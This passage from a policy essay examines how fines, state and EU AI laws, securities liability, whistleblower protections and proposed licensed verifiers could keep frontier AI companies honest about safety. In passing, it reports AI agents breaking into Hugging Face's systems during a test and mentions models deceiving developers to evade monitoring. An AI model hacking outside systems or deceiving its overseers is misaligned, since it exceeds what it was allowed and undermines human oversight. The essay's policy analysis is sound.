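The 10% is the chance that the company is caught, sued and made to pay. If insiders or auditors discover 40% of such lies, and the authorities sue over half of those and win half of the suits, the company pays 10% of the time. Better detection can't make up for a fine that is too small. With a $1 million fine, this company would gain by lying even if it were certain to pay, whereas the $1.5 billion fine deters it once the chance of paying is above about 7%. A company can also lose customers and staff when a lie is exposed, so a small fine may matter mainly because the case makes the lie public.

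Effective penalties also make honest statements more believable. In the earlier example, a "low risk" report raised a reader's confidence that a model was safe from 50% to only 54%, because most unsafe models got the same report. If penalties stopped three-quarters of those false reports, a "low risk" report would raise confidence to 83%. Penalties do not prevent false statements by a company that is sincerely mistaken.

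### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A frontier AI company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban isn't limited to official reports, so it should cover a blog post. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

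The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same duties and the same exemption. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) puts the act into effect on January 1, 2027, and rules out private lawsuits for violations. Large developers must also register with the state, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information in that registration uncorrected.

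The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, but need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

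| Law | Who checks | False statements | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | A state emergency office reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue | Bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exemption | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A new office in the state's financial regulator reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue | Same ban and exemption | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
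| EU AI Act | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Allows fines for giving the regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these companies began in August 2026. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, which would make its maximum European fine about $2 billion. It would take in the equivalent of California's maximum fine about every eight minutes.

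Legislators in both states had considered larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the state legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same tenfold cut in New York, where the limits had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the example above, even a $30 million fine would have had an expected cost of only $3 million.

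Neither state routinely compares a company's private test results with its published summaries. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but neither law makes it hire an auditor. Both states require companies to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report that its agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test.

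Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about that summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is too strong for OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. It is more accurate for Anthropic's, which went undetected for months. Freedman runs Fathom, which backs a federal bill to license outside verifiers.

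### Accusations and a thinner promise

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused four companies of evading, ignoring or weakening their own safety rules. Gallagher describes these allegations, which are not rulings, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and mentions no fine in any of the cases.

Two of them concern models released after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. Gallagher says OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehavior by a model with that rating, and that OpenAI conceded in its own report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods. That month Google released an update to its Deep Think system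 that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then said it had run additional ones.

SB 53 punishes companies for failing to follow their own frameworks, so California could fine OpenAI up to $1 million per violation if a court found that it had broken its framework. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. This framework was much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. California's ban on false statements should still apply to what Anthropic says about its voluntary policy, so the company could be fined for lying about whether it had followed that policy, but probably not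 for openly abandoning it.

The good-faith exemption limits the ban as well. It would almost certainly protect the miscounted survey answer that METR found. That seems right, because a company that risked a fine for every honest error would publish fewer figures. But the exemption also makes lies harder to punish, since a company can argue that it believed what it wrote.

### What a stock-market filing adds

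A company that sells shares in the United States faces much larger claims. If its registration statement contains a materially false statement, or leaves out a fact readers needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion. If a false safety claim had accounted for a quarter of the share price, and the shares lost that much when the truth came out, buyers could claim about $23 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost would be $2.3 billion, more than 20,000 times the expected cost of one violation of SB 53. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else had caused part of the fall.

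Courts also look at how companies word their warnings. A federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 over filings that allegedly warned that something might happen when it already had. Anthropic first wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, then amended the filing nine days before trading began to say that it had met the threshold. Whatever prompted the change, keeping the earlier wording could have exposed the company to a similar claim.

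Securities law protects people from paying too much for shares, which is much narrower than protecting them from AI. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that killed 50 million people and wiped out the company. For someone deciding whether to buy Anthropic shares at $83, that risk would lower the value of each share by less than a cent, so a court might not consider it material, even though it amounts to 5,000 expected deaths. A victim who owned no shares couldn't sue under securities law. The state laws have nearly the opposite scope, since neither counts a fall in share value among the losses that make a risk catastrophic.

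For now, securities law is also less useful for judging OpenAI, because the company submitted its paperwork confidentially and outsiders have no public filing to check. Investors can still sue over false statements, as they can with a public company.

### Why insiders matter

Few outsiders can compare a safety report with the tests behind it, but the staff who ran the tests can. If 20 employees know that a report is false and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If fear of losing their jobs or shares cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 18%.

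In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause threatening to do so. The company released former employees from the promise. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the SEC.

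Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI came from conduct that was legal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

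SB 53 provides some of this protection. A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation, such as dismissal, has to show only that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

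The California Legislature limited these protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it had already dropped contractors from the bill. The table compares the protections with the states' general whistleblower laws and a June 2026 federal draft.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Employees whose work covers critical safety incidents | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
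| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of the law, including SB 53 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees and individual contractors | A suspected breach of the law, or a substantial danger to public health or safety |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Current and former employees and contractors | A suspected breach of federal law on AI |

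Any employee in California can report a safety statement they reasonably believe breaks the law. But an engineer who trains models has no clear protection there for reporting one they think is dangerous but legal, because safety isn't formally part of the job. New York's law would protect the same engineer. These laws mainly cover reports to the authorities or inside the company, so someone who goes to a journalist takes a bigger risk.

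Money, as well as legal protection, can affect whether insiders speak. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and staff who hold shares may lose a lot of money if their warning is true and the share price falls. Staff can also be wrong or reveal details that help criminals, which is a good reason to give them a trusted channel to the government that they can use before going to the press.

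### Telling the government but not the public

A company can show a government agency material that would be too dangerous to publish. California and New York keep incident reports and assessments of internal use out of public records. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must produce anonymized summaries of incidents.

The federal government is keeping its rules for testing frontier AI models secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing these models, under which companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies that may take part will know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary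 rules" for such an important technology.

The government has power over the companies. Forlini writes that in June the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing them back. A reviewer may learn more if it can stop a release than if it can only ask for information. But the public can't tell how demanding the review is, so it can't judge the significance of a model passing.

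Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 27 other organizations asked Trump in September to publish the framework. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but they want to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warn that sharing rules only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and make regulatory capture easier. The signatories range from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen.

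Their request seems reasonable, because publishing the rules of a test doesn't require publishing its questions or a company's secrets. The government's interests may also differ from the public's. For example, it wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which could make it reluctant to delay a release. Outsiders can't judge whether that has happened unless they know what the review requires.

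### Licensed verifiers

Two federal proposals would require outside checks of AI companies. One, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft dated June 2. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months but exempt the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, not by mere carelessness.

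The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) grew out of that framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Large developers would need an independent audit every year of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The largest would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough, since a company could write itself an easy one. The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

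The company would then publish a redacted copy. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought the company had removed too much, the Commerce Department would review the redactions within 30 days. If the bill covered METR's November assessment of Anthropic, someone other than Anthropic could have decided whether each redaction was justified.

The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated an uncorrected false statement as a continuing violation, leaving it up for a year could cost $365 million. A fine of that size would deter a company with $100 million to gain if its chance of paying were above about 27%. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating the restriction could bring fines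 of up to $10 million a day.

But the bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only the reports that companies publish with their models, and only statements they know to be inaccurate or misleading. According to Trahan's summary, the bill is meant to displace closely related state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If it does, a false claim in a blog post could fall outside both the bill and the displaced state laws, though general laws against deception would remain in force.

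ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while a market of verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines partly support this objection. The government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest companies would have up to a year after it licensed the first available verifier to hire one. ARI also points out that the bill provides no channel for whistleblowers, although the June draft protected them. Dropping that protection weakens the rest of the bill, because a verifier can easily miss a record that nobody tells it about.

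Supporters value the bill's flexibility. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, calls it the most promising proposal so far because it licenses experts to judge each company's methods instead of writing technical standards into law. That flexibility makes the verifiers' independence more important. Verifiers would have to show they were independent of the industry, and could lose their licenses if models they had approved proved inadequately protected. But each company would still choose its own verifier, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

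The cost would fall mostly on companies that can afford it. The six-monthly assessments would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years. Assessments costing $50 million a year would be at most 1.5% of such a company's average annual AI spending. The annual audit would also apply to some smaller companies. A company that had spent $1 billion but earned only $60 million over three years would pay a quarter of its average annual revenue for a $5 million audit.

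LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A subpoena for the redacted evidence

Congress could get some of the evidence without a new law. Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, which would require the company to hand over documents or testify. Mowshowitz endorses the idea and thinks Congress should see METR's full report on the speed of Anthropic's research, along with everything else that Amodei and the company know.

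Knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, and prosecutors can charge individuals as well as companies. An executive who might go to prison has a reason to tell the truth even when a fine would be trivial for the company. Congress could also ask for forecasts and staff objections that no law requires Anthropic to publish.

However, members of Congress or their staff might leak trade secrets, and a hostile committee could publish the most embarrassing passages out of context. A closed session with a written public summary would reduce both risks, but the public would then have to rely on Congress's account.

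Congress would also have to decide which companies to subpoena. METR's redacted report exists because Anthropic gave METR access, so if Congress subpoenaed only Anthropic, its competitors would learn that inviting an evaluator creates documents Congress can demand. Requesting the same forecasts and test results from OpenAI, Google and Meta would avoid giving them that impression, and it would let outsiders compare the companies, which they still cannot do.
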